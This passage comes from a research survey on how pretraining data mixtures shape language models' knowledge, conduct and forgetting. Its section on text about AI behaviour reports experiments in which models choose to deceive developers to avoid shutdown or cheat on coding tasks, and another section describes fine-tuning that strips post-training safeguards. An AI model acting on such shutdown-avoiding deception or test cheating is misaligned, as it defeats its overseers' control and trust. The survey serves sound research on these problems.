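If loss on task text is the better guide, a developer can tune the mixture to lower it. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and trained 512 models of 50 million parameters on different topic mixtures. They fitted a regression to predict the loss on correct answers to MMLU and HellaSwag from the topic mixture. On 50 mixtures left out of the fit, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.89 for MMLU and 0.94 for HellaSwag, compared with 0.79 and 0.80 for the exponential law of Ye and colleagues.

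The two tests called for very different mixtures:

| Topic | Share of the corpus | Predicted best for MMLU | Predicted best for HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 0.1% | 12.3% |

The best share of the training data to give a topic depends on the questions the model will have to answer. A developer would more than double the share of health text for one test and cut it for the other.

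Wettig and colleagues then trained one-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens, using a mixture that balanced the two target tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. Reweighting the topics raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 51.6% to 53.7%. Most of the gain was on tasks they had not targeted, such as the easier ARC questions, where accuracy rose from 62.2% to 70.3%. MMLU accuracy rose by 1.1 points, but HellaSwag accuracy fell by 1.3. Ranking losses accurately in tiny models therefore did not guarantee a better score in a larger one.

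Sorting pages by format as well, such as tutorials or academic writing, raised the average to 54.6%. Keeping only the pages rated most educational gave 54.2% without tuning the mixture proportions. The filtered model was worse than the unfiltered baseline at predicting held-out web text (perplexity of 14.7 against 12.1) but scored higher on MMLU (34.3% against 30.3%).

Part of the filter's effect comes from changing the shares of topics and formats in the data. When Wettig and colleagues copied only the filter's topic shares and drew pages at random within each topic, they got 29% of its gain in average accuracy. Copying the shares of all 576 combinations of topic and format gave 84%. Shares can evidently reproduce most of the gain if the categories are fine enough, but a single percentage for a topic such as "health" leaves out most of what the filter selects for.

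### How often a small model points to the better corpus

Developers could skip loss and compare small models' scores on tasks. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often this leads to the right choice of corpus. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the corpus that gave small models the higher average score on ten tasks also did so at 1 billion parameters.

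Experiments with models of 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of pairs of corpora correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same amount of computation. Some of the wrong choices probably mattered little, because the hardest corpora to rank are those that give nearly equal scores. For some corpora, the scores of one-billion-parameter models varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to two points.

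The figure also covers tasks with very different results. Magnusson and colleagues could rank corpora for the easier ARC questions with a hundred-thousandth of the full computation, but for BoolQ they needed partly trained versions of the large models. On programming tests, small models scored too low for their accuracy to be useful for ranking corpora. Using the probability the models assigned to the correct answer instead raised the success rate to 80%, but the same change did not help on mathematics tests.

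Most of the 25 corpora differ in their sources or filtering, and only a few are blends of the same two collections in different proportions. The 80% figure is therefore better evidence about choosing between corpora than about choosing whether medicine should make up 5% or 10% of a mixture.

### Predicting scores from the mixture

Theories of mixing don't yet extend to task scores. Dai and Zheng, for instance, leave them to future work. Several recent methods instead fit a second formula to get from losses to scores. In the CAMEL study, Li and colleagues predict accuracy on a benchmark *b* as

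$$\text{Acc}_b = C_b + \frac{A_b}{1 + \exp(\mathbf{k}_b \cdot \mathbf{L} + B_b)}$$

**L** is a list of losses on different validation texts, and **k**ᵦ gives each loss a weight for that benchmark. The S-shaped curve can fit scores that stay low, climb quickly and then level off. It fitted 14 benchmarks with low error, but Li and colleagues needed more than 200 validation sets to fit it accurately. They could also use many checkpoints from a single training run as data points, which makes a good fit easier than if every point came from a new mixture.

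Developers at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used a much bolder extrapolation to choose the mixture for a family of open models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes three candidate mixtures, including a web-heavy one with 36.8% web text and 4.1% instruction data (questions with good answers), and an instruction-heavy one with 23.0% web text and 13.1% instruction data. The developers trained 33 small models on each mixture, extrapolated the loss curves to 20 trillion tokens, and used a regression fitted to other models to predict scores on 13 benchmarks from the losses.

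| Mixture | Measured average score, 1.5B model | Predicted average score, 31B model |
|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.6 | 57.4 |
| Instruction-heavy | 40.5 | 55.1 |

The instruction-heavy mixture did best in the small model but was predicted to do worst in the large one, and the developers chose the web-heavy mixture. The reversal is plausible because instruction data helps early and its benefit soon levels off. By a rough count, the instruction-heavy mixture would also have repeated its instruction data about four times over 20 trillion tokens, and short trials cannot show the effect of that repetition. But the planned run was about 340 times longer than the largest trial, and training only the chosen mixture at full size cannot confirm that the others would have done worse.

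Hamidieh and colleagues fit a separate law for each benchmark. In their formula, the best mixture for a task depends on how long the model is trained but not on its size, so a reversal like this one could come only from the longer run.

Other work improves the validation text or the way researchers check predictions. *CLIVO* (2026) measures the loss on 10,000 example questions for each of 128 fine-tuning mixtures. It keeps the 64 examples whose losses best track the target score and gives more weight to the most informative. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) tests its predictions against 96 reference models and reports a separate rank correlation for the best quarter of them. The separate correlation is useful because a method can get a high overall correlation just by recognising bad mixtures.

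Nearly all these tests use general benchmarks, so there is little evidence on how well such methods predict a medical or legal score for an unseen pretraining mixture. The closest experiment involves fine-tuning on biomedical material. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) estimated how seven types of training task affect one another, used the estimates to choose which types to keep, and recorded the predicted effects before 54 test runs. The runs covered three reasoning skills in three settings, one based on PubMed and two on neuroscience.

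In one of the nine combinations, the method kept all seven task types and so predicted no change. Accuracy rose clearly in six of the other eight and fell in two, though by little enough to be chance. The average change, ignoring direction, was about six points. A simpler forecast based only on the number of task types predicted a loss in every case. Most of the gain came from dropping one task type, and both mixtures in each comparison had 6,000 examples, so the experiment is evidence about which task types to include rather than how much biomedical text a model needs.

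## Whether the mixture sets a model's values, tone and refusals

A model that passes a medical exam can still be rude to patients or give dangerous advice. Developers usually shape conduct by fine-tuning, but the knowledge and examples of behaviour in the pretraining text also affect it. There is much stronger evidence that developers can control conduct by leaving out knowledge than by adjusting the examples.

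### Removing a subject almost completely

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether removing a hazardous subject from the training text keeps a model ignorant of it. They filtered out biology topics with possible harmful uses and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared nearly half of them, so the strict filter must also have removed a lot of harmless text.

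The filtered models did no better than chance on the removed topics in a test where models rated each possible answer separately. Their general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

The filtered models also resisted learning the removed topics later, when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about those topics. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a hazardous topic comes up. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same fine-tuning didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. The likely reason is that circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge the model still has, and filtered models have little of that knowledge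 to recover.

Filtered models could still use documents supplied with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the removed topics, and the filtered models did well when given research abstracts that contained the answers. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, out of their models' training data. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable decline in other subjects, including biology. Removing whole medical documents left the largest model with a loss on medical text that an unfiltered model would reach with about a thirtieth of the computation, while removing only the medical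 tokens within documents reduced that fraction to less than 1/7,000.

The difference probably arises because a document filter leaves in medical sentences from documents that are mostly about something else. Even a negligible percentage of remaining medical text can evidently teach a model a good deal. Both kinds of filtering also became more effective as the models grew, so larger models did not make up for the missing text.

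Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, models trained with medical tokens filtered out applied what they had learned to new cases better than an unfiltered model did. This is evidence against the worry that a model without medical knowledge might not recognise the medical questions it should refuse.

Developers can make a subject even harder to relearn by training against it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To reach an unfiltered model's medical loss, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of PubMed fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone.

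This is the most dependable effect of a mixture on a model's behaviour, but it has limits. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that someone able to fine-tune for 100 steps could probably do thousands more. They expect good text on a hazardous subject to be harder to obtain than the extra training. Medical text is easy to find, so leaving medicine out of pretraining would delay a determined developer more than it would stop one.

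### Why some toxic text can make a model easier to correct

Removing insults from the training data makes a model more polite to some extent. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language, but they were also the worst at recognising it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this trade-off after developers have corrected the model. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4, a fairly clean dataset, plus text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained two models on each mixture. They kept the amount of C4 text constant so that any harm could not come from having less clean text.

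They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful language. They also tried steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes, as well as ordinary fine-tuning and preference training. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, for responses to prompts from Toxigen, a collection of benign and hateful statements about demographic groups. It also gives the loss on general web text, which shows how much each correction damaged the model.

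| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text | Loss, no 4chan text | Loss, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

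Without correction, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. After any of the corrections, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model. Weak steering of the 4chan model worked better than strong steering of the clean model and did much less damage. The benefit depended heavily on the method, though, and was less than two points with ordinary fine-tuning.

In Li and colleagues' explanation, each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity, and these directions overlap because the model has more concepts than dimensions. If the directions for toxicity and slang have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from slang. With a similarity of 0.3, the same push would move it only 0.3 units away from slang.

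In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as its share of the training data rose. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the larger models' internal activity identified toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. When the direction for toxicity is clearer, steering can remove more toxicity before it damages the model's other abilities.

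Even with correction, adding more 4chan text lowered toxicity only up to a point. Steering worked best when 4chan made up 10% of the data. After preference training, toxicity on Toxigen prompts was lowest at a 15% share, at 26.9, and rose to 29.3 at 20%. Without correction, models trained on no 4chan text were the least toxic. A developer therefore needs to know what training will follow before choosing the best share. The models were also small and trained on at most 26 billion tokens, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

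Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that diluting harmful examples with clean ones during fine-tuning need not weaken their effect and can strengthen it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing a subject works much better than removing abuse because filtering can remove knowledge more easily than tendencies. Detailed scientific facts come from a small part of the training text, and a model can't work them out if that part is missing. Being insulting or agreeing to a harmful request takes no particular fact. This is a hypothesis, but it fits their tests of models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content. Those models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered text.

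### Text about how AI systems behave

Language models are also trained on text about AI, including many stories in which it deceives people or seizes power. *Alignment Pretraining* compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

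The models then answered questions that offered a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving a developer to avoid being shut down. Some questions described situations like those covered in the synthetic documents, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, matching questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
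|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. An equal amount of bad examples had only a small effect, and none on the textbook questions, so the size of a share is a poor guide to its effect.

The models then went through identical fine-tuning and preference training, and were tested with a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on good examples made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, though it had done worse before fine-tuning. As with toxic text, including bad behaviour in the earlier training data may have made it easier to train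 away.

The timing of the text also mattered. When the researchers spread the good examples over the whole of pretraining, the final model made harmful choices 13.2% of the time. When they instead added about a tenth as many examples in the last 1% of training, the rate was 15.2%, so good examples making up only about 0.1% of all tokens reduced harmful choices almost as much. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also found that timing matters, using refusal examples and harmful texts rewritten with warnings. Introducing them in the middle of pretraining produced the safest models when answers were generated in the usual way, but introducing them at the start was best with another generation method, SafeBeam.

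The results of *Alignment Pretraining* come from one training run per mixture and from simple two-choice questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents in more realistic conditions. Researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of the good examples and another on the same amount of the bad ones. A third copy had neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but gave them no safety training.

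On the original questions, the three models still differed in the expected direction, but by less. The choice between good and bad examples had little effect on the behaviour users would see. In conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tasks where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems they could solve only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents may simply have made the topic of AI safety more prominent to the model.

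### When later training overrides earlier text

The text a model is trained on before fine-tuning most clearly influences its behaviour where fine-tuning doesn't settle what the model should do. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about their intended values.

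Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later examples can undo this. They invented a job, assigning crews to trading ships, and trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about AI dispatchers. The dispatchers followed a charter of fair rules in one version of the text and chose the cheapest crew in the other. The model then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice.

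When the two principles conflicted, the model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%. In the opposite experiment, the same number of charter examples reduced profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%.

The model that no longer followed the charter could still recite it, and in conversation it endorsed the rules about as often as before. A developer who checked its values only by asking about them would have missed the change.

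Earlier text was also a weak substitute for demonstrations. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two 53% of the time, which is far from reliable but well above the 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and in a simple fictional setting, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial models. However, the problem persisted in the largest model they tested, which had 110 billion parameters.

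### A language's share and the politics of the answers

Some national-language projects want a model that reflects their country's culture as well as its language. Comparisons of released models suggest that the training languages affect a model's cultural values. Kim and Baek (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, found that open models tended to judge cultural values from a Western perspective, and that training on multilingual text was associated with less of this bias.

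But released models differ in much more than their mixtures. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects the training text, the languages the model supports and the rules for moderating its answers, and that outsiders can't easily separate these. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A Chinese model's answer about China's government could therefore come from its training text or from a rule imposed later.

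Comparing the same model in two languages avoids part of this problem. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), all 11 models, including those from outside China, were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English. This suggests that the training text in each language matters, but the study did not change any model's training data, so it shows only an association.

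The best causal evidence comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model whose original training data included relatively little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, another on other state-controlled news about similar events, and a third on a random sample of Chinese web text. They then gave all three the same kind of fine-tuning in English.

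After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but smaller effect. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy, while the one trained on the same number of ordinary web pages called it an autocracy.

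Both models had been trained on the same number of Chinese documents, so the amount of Chinese text alone could not determine their political answers. The experiment varied the number of documents used in continued pretraining, but nobody has yet shown how political answers change as a language's share rises in a full pretraining run. Waight and colleagues say that training many large models on different mixtures would be too expensive.

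A source's overall share can also understate its influence on a particular topic. Researchers found that 1.64% of documents in a large open collection of Chinese web text overlapped substantially with state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the figure ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the overlapping documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would leave most of this text in the corpus. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified state media from 136 countries in pretraining corpora, so the problem extends beyond Chinese text.

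Commercial models show a pattern that fits the experiment. When Waight and colleagues put the same questions about China to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. In a comparison of 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, the models favoured the government more in the local language than in English where the press was less free. Where the press was freest, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or less so. Good Authority, a politics site, reports the same pattern for a newer model, GPT-5.5, in an audit of 38 countries. These comparisons are correlational, but they would be hard to explain by the amount of text in each language alone.

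Matching a population's values is even harder than shifting a model's answers. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) found that fine-tuning a small multilingual model in one language changed the cultural values it expressed in other languages and brought them somewhat closer to human survey results, though the match remained poor. A government that pays for more text in its own language may well get a more fluent model, but the views the model expresses will depend on who wrote that text and how the developer trains the model afterwards.

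## Continued pretraining and models built for one field

Few hospitals, law firms or small countries can afford to pretrain a large model from scratch. Most makers of specialist models therefore start from a finished general model and continue its pretraining. They collect text from their field, mix in some general text, and raise the learning rate, which had fallen close to zero by the end of the original run. Then they train for perhaps ten billion more tokens, a tiny fraction of the number used in the original run.

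During this run they track the domain loss and the general loss, which is the loss on unseen general text. The domain loss nearly always falls, but the general loss tends to rise because the changes that fit the model to court judgments also disturb what it had learned about other subjects. Researchers call this forgetting, and they call the general text mixed in to limit it replay. If the original model's developers have kept their training text private, as they often do, the replay has to come from a similar public collection.

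### A formula for the gain and the loss

Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, extended the idea of a mixing law from training from scratch to continued pretraining. They use one formula for both losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(r+\varepsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

For the domain loss, *r* is the domain's share of the new mixture. For the general loss, *r* is the share of general text, and the constants differ.

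*E* is again the part of the loss that cannot be removed. The next two terms fall as the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of tokens in the continued run, *D*, grow. The last term falls as the share rises, steeply at first and then slowly. The small constant *ε*, typically about 0.1, keeps this term finite when the share is zero, since a pretrained model can already predict legal text to some extent before continued pretraining.

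Que and colleagues also put *r* in the numerator of the third term because extra training helps more when more of the text is relevant. If *η* is 2, for example, halving the share cuts the benefit of each additional token to a quarter. A larger share raises this term, so they force *C* to be large enough that the total loss still falls whenever the share rises.

They tested the law on text from six fields (code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine), using Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters and nine mixtures ranging from 0% to 100% domain text. It explained 98% of the variation in domain loss and 99.7% of the variation in general loss. When they left one model size out of the fit, it still explained about 95% of the variation in domain loss and 97% in general loss. Some of that variation comes from model size and training length, whose effects are easier to predict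 than the effect of the mixture. The fit was worst for medicine, possibly because the medical text was in Chinese and the rest was in English.

Two of their examples show how a developer could use the law. In the first, a 1.8-billion-parameter model was to train on 10 billion tokens of chemistry and general text, and its general loss could rise by at most 3% from 2.860. The law predicted that the highest chemistry share within this limit was 92.4%. In the real run, the general loss was 2.9445, against a predicted 2.9458, and the chemistry loss was 1.7291, against a predicted 1.7284.

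In the second example, the researchers had only 5 billion tokens of music and wanted to know how much general text to add to minimise music loss. The law predicted an optimal music share of 73.2%, which means adding about 1.8 billion general tokens. Of the ten shares they tried, this one did give the lowest loss, 0.731. But the losses ranged only from 0.731 to 0.750 and fluctuated between neighbouring shares, so the result supports a share of around three quarters better than it supports 73.2% specifically.

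Fitting the law for a new field takes many training runs. A second version adds a term for how easy the field is to learn, which the researchers estimate from the model's starting loss and how fast that loss falls in the first steps. When fitted to four fields and tested on the other two, this version explained 86% of the variation in domain loss, which is good enough for a first guess, and used about 1% of the usual training compute in the new field.

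### The critical mixture ratio

A developer may instead want to know how much domain text a model can take before its general ability suffers too much. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, call this limit the critical mixture ratio. It is the largest domain share for which, by the end of the planned run, the general loss is no more than a set tolerance above its starting value and has practically stopped rising. They require the loss to have stopped rising because in their runs it rose at first and later fell again, provided the domain share wasn't too high.

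They compute the ratio in four steps:

1. They continue the pretraining of a model on several mixtures, with domain shares such as 1/8, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2.
2. They fit a power law to the general loss at the end of these runs and rule out every share for which it predicts a rise above the tolerance, which they set at 0.05.
3. For each share, they fit a curve to the general loss during training and find the point where the rise stops.
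4. They fit another power law that links each share to the number of tokens at which this happens. The critical ratio is the share for which the rise stops exactly at the end of the run.

Gu and colleagues pretrained their own models on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code, then continued training for another 20 billion tokens. For financial text, the critical ratio was 29.8% for a model with 460 million parameters, 34.9% with 940 million, 41.4% with 1.6 billion and 47.8% with 3.1 billion. Larger models have more capacity for new material. Training for longer also raises the ratio, because the general loss has more time to recover.

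For academic papers, the smallest model's ratio was 36.7%, seven percentage points higher than for finance. Academic papers already made up about 10% of the original training text and finance made up less, so the researchers conclude that a model can take a larger share of text that resembles what it has seen before. This is plausible, but it rests on two fields and one model size. The researchers also measured only losses, and their method cannot predict a large model's ratio from runs on a small one.

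Much of the gap between the proportions that the two 2024 studies treat as safe, 92% for chemistry and 30% to 48% for finance, probably comes from their definitions. A 3% rise in a loss of 2.86 is 0.086, which is a looser limit than 0.05, and Que and colleagues do not require the general loss to stop rising. In their formula, extra tokens never raise the predicted loss. The critical ratio therefore depends on the chosen tolerance as well as on the model and the text.

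### How little general text prevents forgetting

The most encouraging answer came from Apple. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that 1% of general text was enough to prevent most forgetting. They trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on small collections from 12 fields and stopped each run when the domain loss was lowest. The general loss afterwards followed

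$$L_{\text{general}} = L_0 + \frac{A\,D_{\text{ft}}^{\,\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

*L*₀ is the general loss before the extra training, *D*<sub>ft</sub> is the number of unique tokens in the domain collection, and *p* is the share of general text. A larger collection causes more forgetting because the model trains for longer before its domain loss stops improving. In the formula, adding general text has the same effect as making the model larger, and the constant *B* sets the size of that effect.

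With the published constants for PubMed abstracts (*B* = 523, *α* = 0.78), mixing in 1% general text multiplies *N* by 6.2 and cuts the middle term by 76%. Mixing in 5% cuts it by 92%. At 1%, the cut is 96% for a collection of mathematics exercises, which looks very unlike web text, and 63% for American court opinions. *E* is about 0.05 in nearly every field and does not depend on the share of general text. Bethune and colleagues attribute *E* to restarting training at a higher learning rate, which would undo some of the original fine adjustment even if all the new text were general.

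But their largest collection had 30 million tokens, about the length of a few hundred books, while a national-language project may have billions. A collection 100 times larger would increase the middle term about eightfold with the PubMed exponent of 0.45, if the formula still holds at that size.

In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested larger collections on newer models. They trained Nemotron, a 12-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, on about 12 billion tokens of legal or German text mixed with text from its original training. The last column of the table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across four groups of multiple-choice tests.

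| New text | General text in the mixture | Domain loss | Rise in general loss | Drop on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Legal | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Legal | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| German | 0% | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| German | 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| German | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| German | 65% | 1.872 | 0.051 | 2.9 |

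In the legal runs, including 10% general text removed 77% of the rise in general loss, which is consistent with Bethune and colleagues' findings, and didn't make the model worse on legal text. But it removed only 45% of the drop in test accuracy, and even with 50% general text the model lost 3.6 points. The finding that 1% is enough comes from short runs on small collections, judged by loss, so a developer with billions of tokens of legal text shouldn't rely on it. Thede and colleagues also used a peak learning rate four times as high as in the two 2024 studies, which probably made the forgetting worse.

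The pattern holds for larger models. A 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 lost 9.1 points on the general tests when trained on German alone and 4.4 when 32% of the training text was general. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) also reports that training on a mixture instead of domain text alone lowered performance by an average of 0.57% in the target field and raised it by 11.99% in general fields. The mixed runs used more tokens, though, so longer training partly explains why the loss in the target field was so small.

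The table can also test the critical mixture ratio. Under the tolerance of 0.05 that Gu and colleagues chose, a mixture with 35% German already just fails for Nemotron. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, a mixture with 83% German passes easily, with a rise of 0.035. The same German corpus therefore has a safe share of less than 35% in one model and at least 83% in another. (Thede and colleagues count only the sources on which the loss rose, so their measure is somewhat stricter.)

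The Qwen model with 83% German passes, yet it lost 5.2 points on the tests, more than the 2.9 lost by the Nemotron model with 35% German, which fails. One reason is that Qwen's original training text is not public, so the researchers had to use Nemotron's text for replay. Qwen could lower its loss on that text by learning its peculiarities, without keeping its own abilities. Most developers who adapt somebody else's model also lack the original training text, so their general loss is a doubtful guide to what the model has forgotten.

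Without replay, legal text caused more forgetting than German in both models, although German might seem further from the original training data. About 82% of the legal corpus came from a single collection, so the narrowness of the new data may matter as well as its distance from the original data.

### Domain tokens, averaging and replay that varies

Thede and colleagues also ran some mixtures for about twice as long, which helps separate the effect of a domain's share from the effect of its token count. With 50% legal text and 24.3 billion tokens in total, the model saw about 12 billion legal tokens, as many as in the shorter run on legal text alone. Its legal loss was almost the same as in that run (0.976 against 0.972), but its general loss rose by 0.057 instead of 0.553. The legal loss depended on the number of legal tokens, and the other half of the mixture determined how much the model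 forgot. A developer who can afford the extra training can get nearly all of the gain with half the share of legal text.

The longer run also showed slightly more forgetting than the shorter one with the same 50% share (0.057 against 0.024). This differs from the result of Gu and colleagues, where the general loss recovered with more training, and from the D-CPT law, which assumes that more training lowers it.

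Averaging model parameters can also limit forgetting, without changing the mixture. Thede and colleagues averaged the parameters of the model trained only on legal text with those of the original model, giving the legal model a weight of 60%. The averaged model had a legal loss of 1.013 and had lost 3.0 points on the general tests. The model trained on equal parts of legal and general text had a better legal loss, 0.992, but had lost 3.6 points. The averaged model thus kept slightly more of its measured general ability, even though all its new training text was legal, and the averaging required no further training. However, its general loss rose by 0.256, compared with 0.024 for the equal mixture, so here too the general loss and the general tests rank the models differently.

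*Replay on Demand* is named after a method that doesn't fix the share of general text in advance. At each step, the method scores twice as many passages as it needs, and the model trains on the higher-scoring half. A legal passage scores highly if the model predicts it much worse than a legal specialist model does, and a general passage scores highly if the model predicts it worse than it did at the start. At first, nearly all the selected passages are legal. As the model learns the law and forgets other things, the method selects more general text, which makes up 19% to 32% of the batches by the end, depending on the model and the domain.

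On legal text with Nemotron, this method gave the same domain loss as a fixed 10% of general text, but general loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and the drop was 4.9 points instead of 6.7. In some comparisons it did worse than fixed replay. On German with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, for example, it lost 6.1 points, while a fixed 17% lost 5.2. Each run was done once, so small differences mean little. The content of the general text also mattered, because two mixtures with 20% general text can protect the model from forgetting quite different kinds of material. In the German run with Nemotron, the method drew up to 2.1 times as much as usual from the kinds of web text the model was forgetting fastest, and less than usual from mathematics textbooks, which it remembered well.

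*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) likewise concludes that forgetting depends on the training conditions and is not inevitable in continued training. It adds that a single sampling ratio is hard to transfer between scales.

### When general text helps the specialism

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay, or mixing pretraining data into later training, can improve a model's specialised abilities, although developers usually see it as a sacrifice they make to keep its general ones. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then trained them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, with the total number of tokens fixed. Adding some web text to the last stage lowered the loss on all three kinds of target text. In the best case, a model trained without replay would have needed 1.87 times as much target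 text to do as well.

Kotha and Liang then continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 200 million tokens of Basque, a language that makes up about 0.035% of Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages. Adding general text raised accuracy on a Basque test of common sense by up to 2%. They suggest that general text steadies the first steps of training and stops the model from overfitting a small collection. The benefit was largest when the model had seen little of the target text before. When domain text is scarce, training on it alone is therefore a poor choice, even for someone who cares only about the domain.

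The effect of a domain's share also depends on when the model first sees domain text. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, compared adding domain text only at the end of training with mixing a little of it in from the start. They used 300 million tokens each of chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs, and pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens with a domain share between 0% and 5%. They then trained each model on the domain text alone until it stopped improving.

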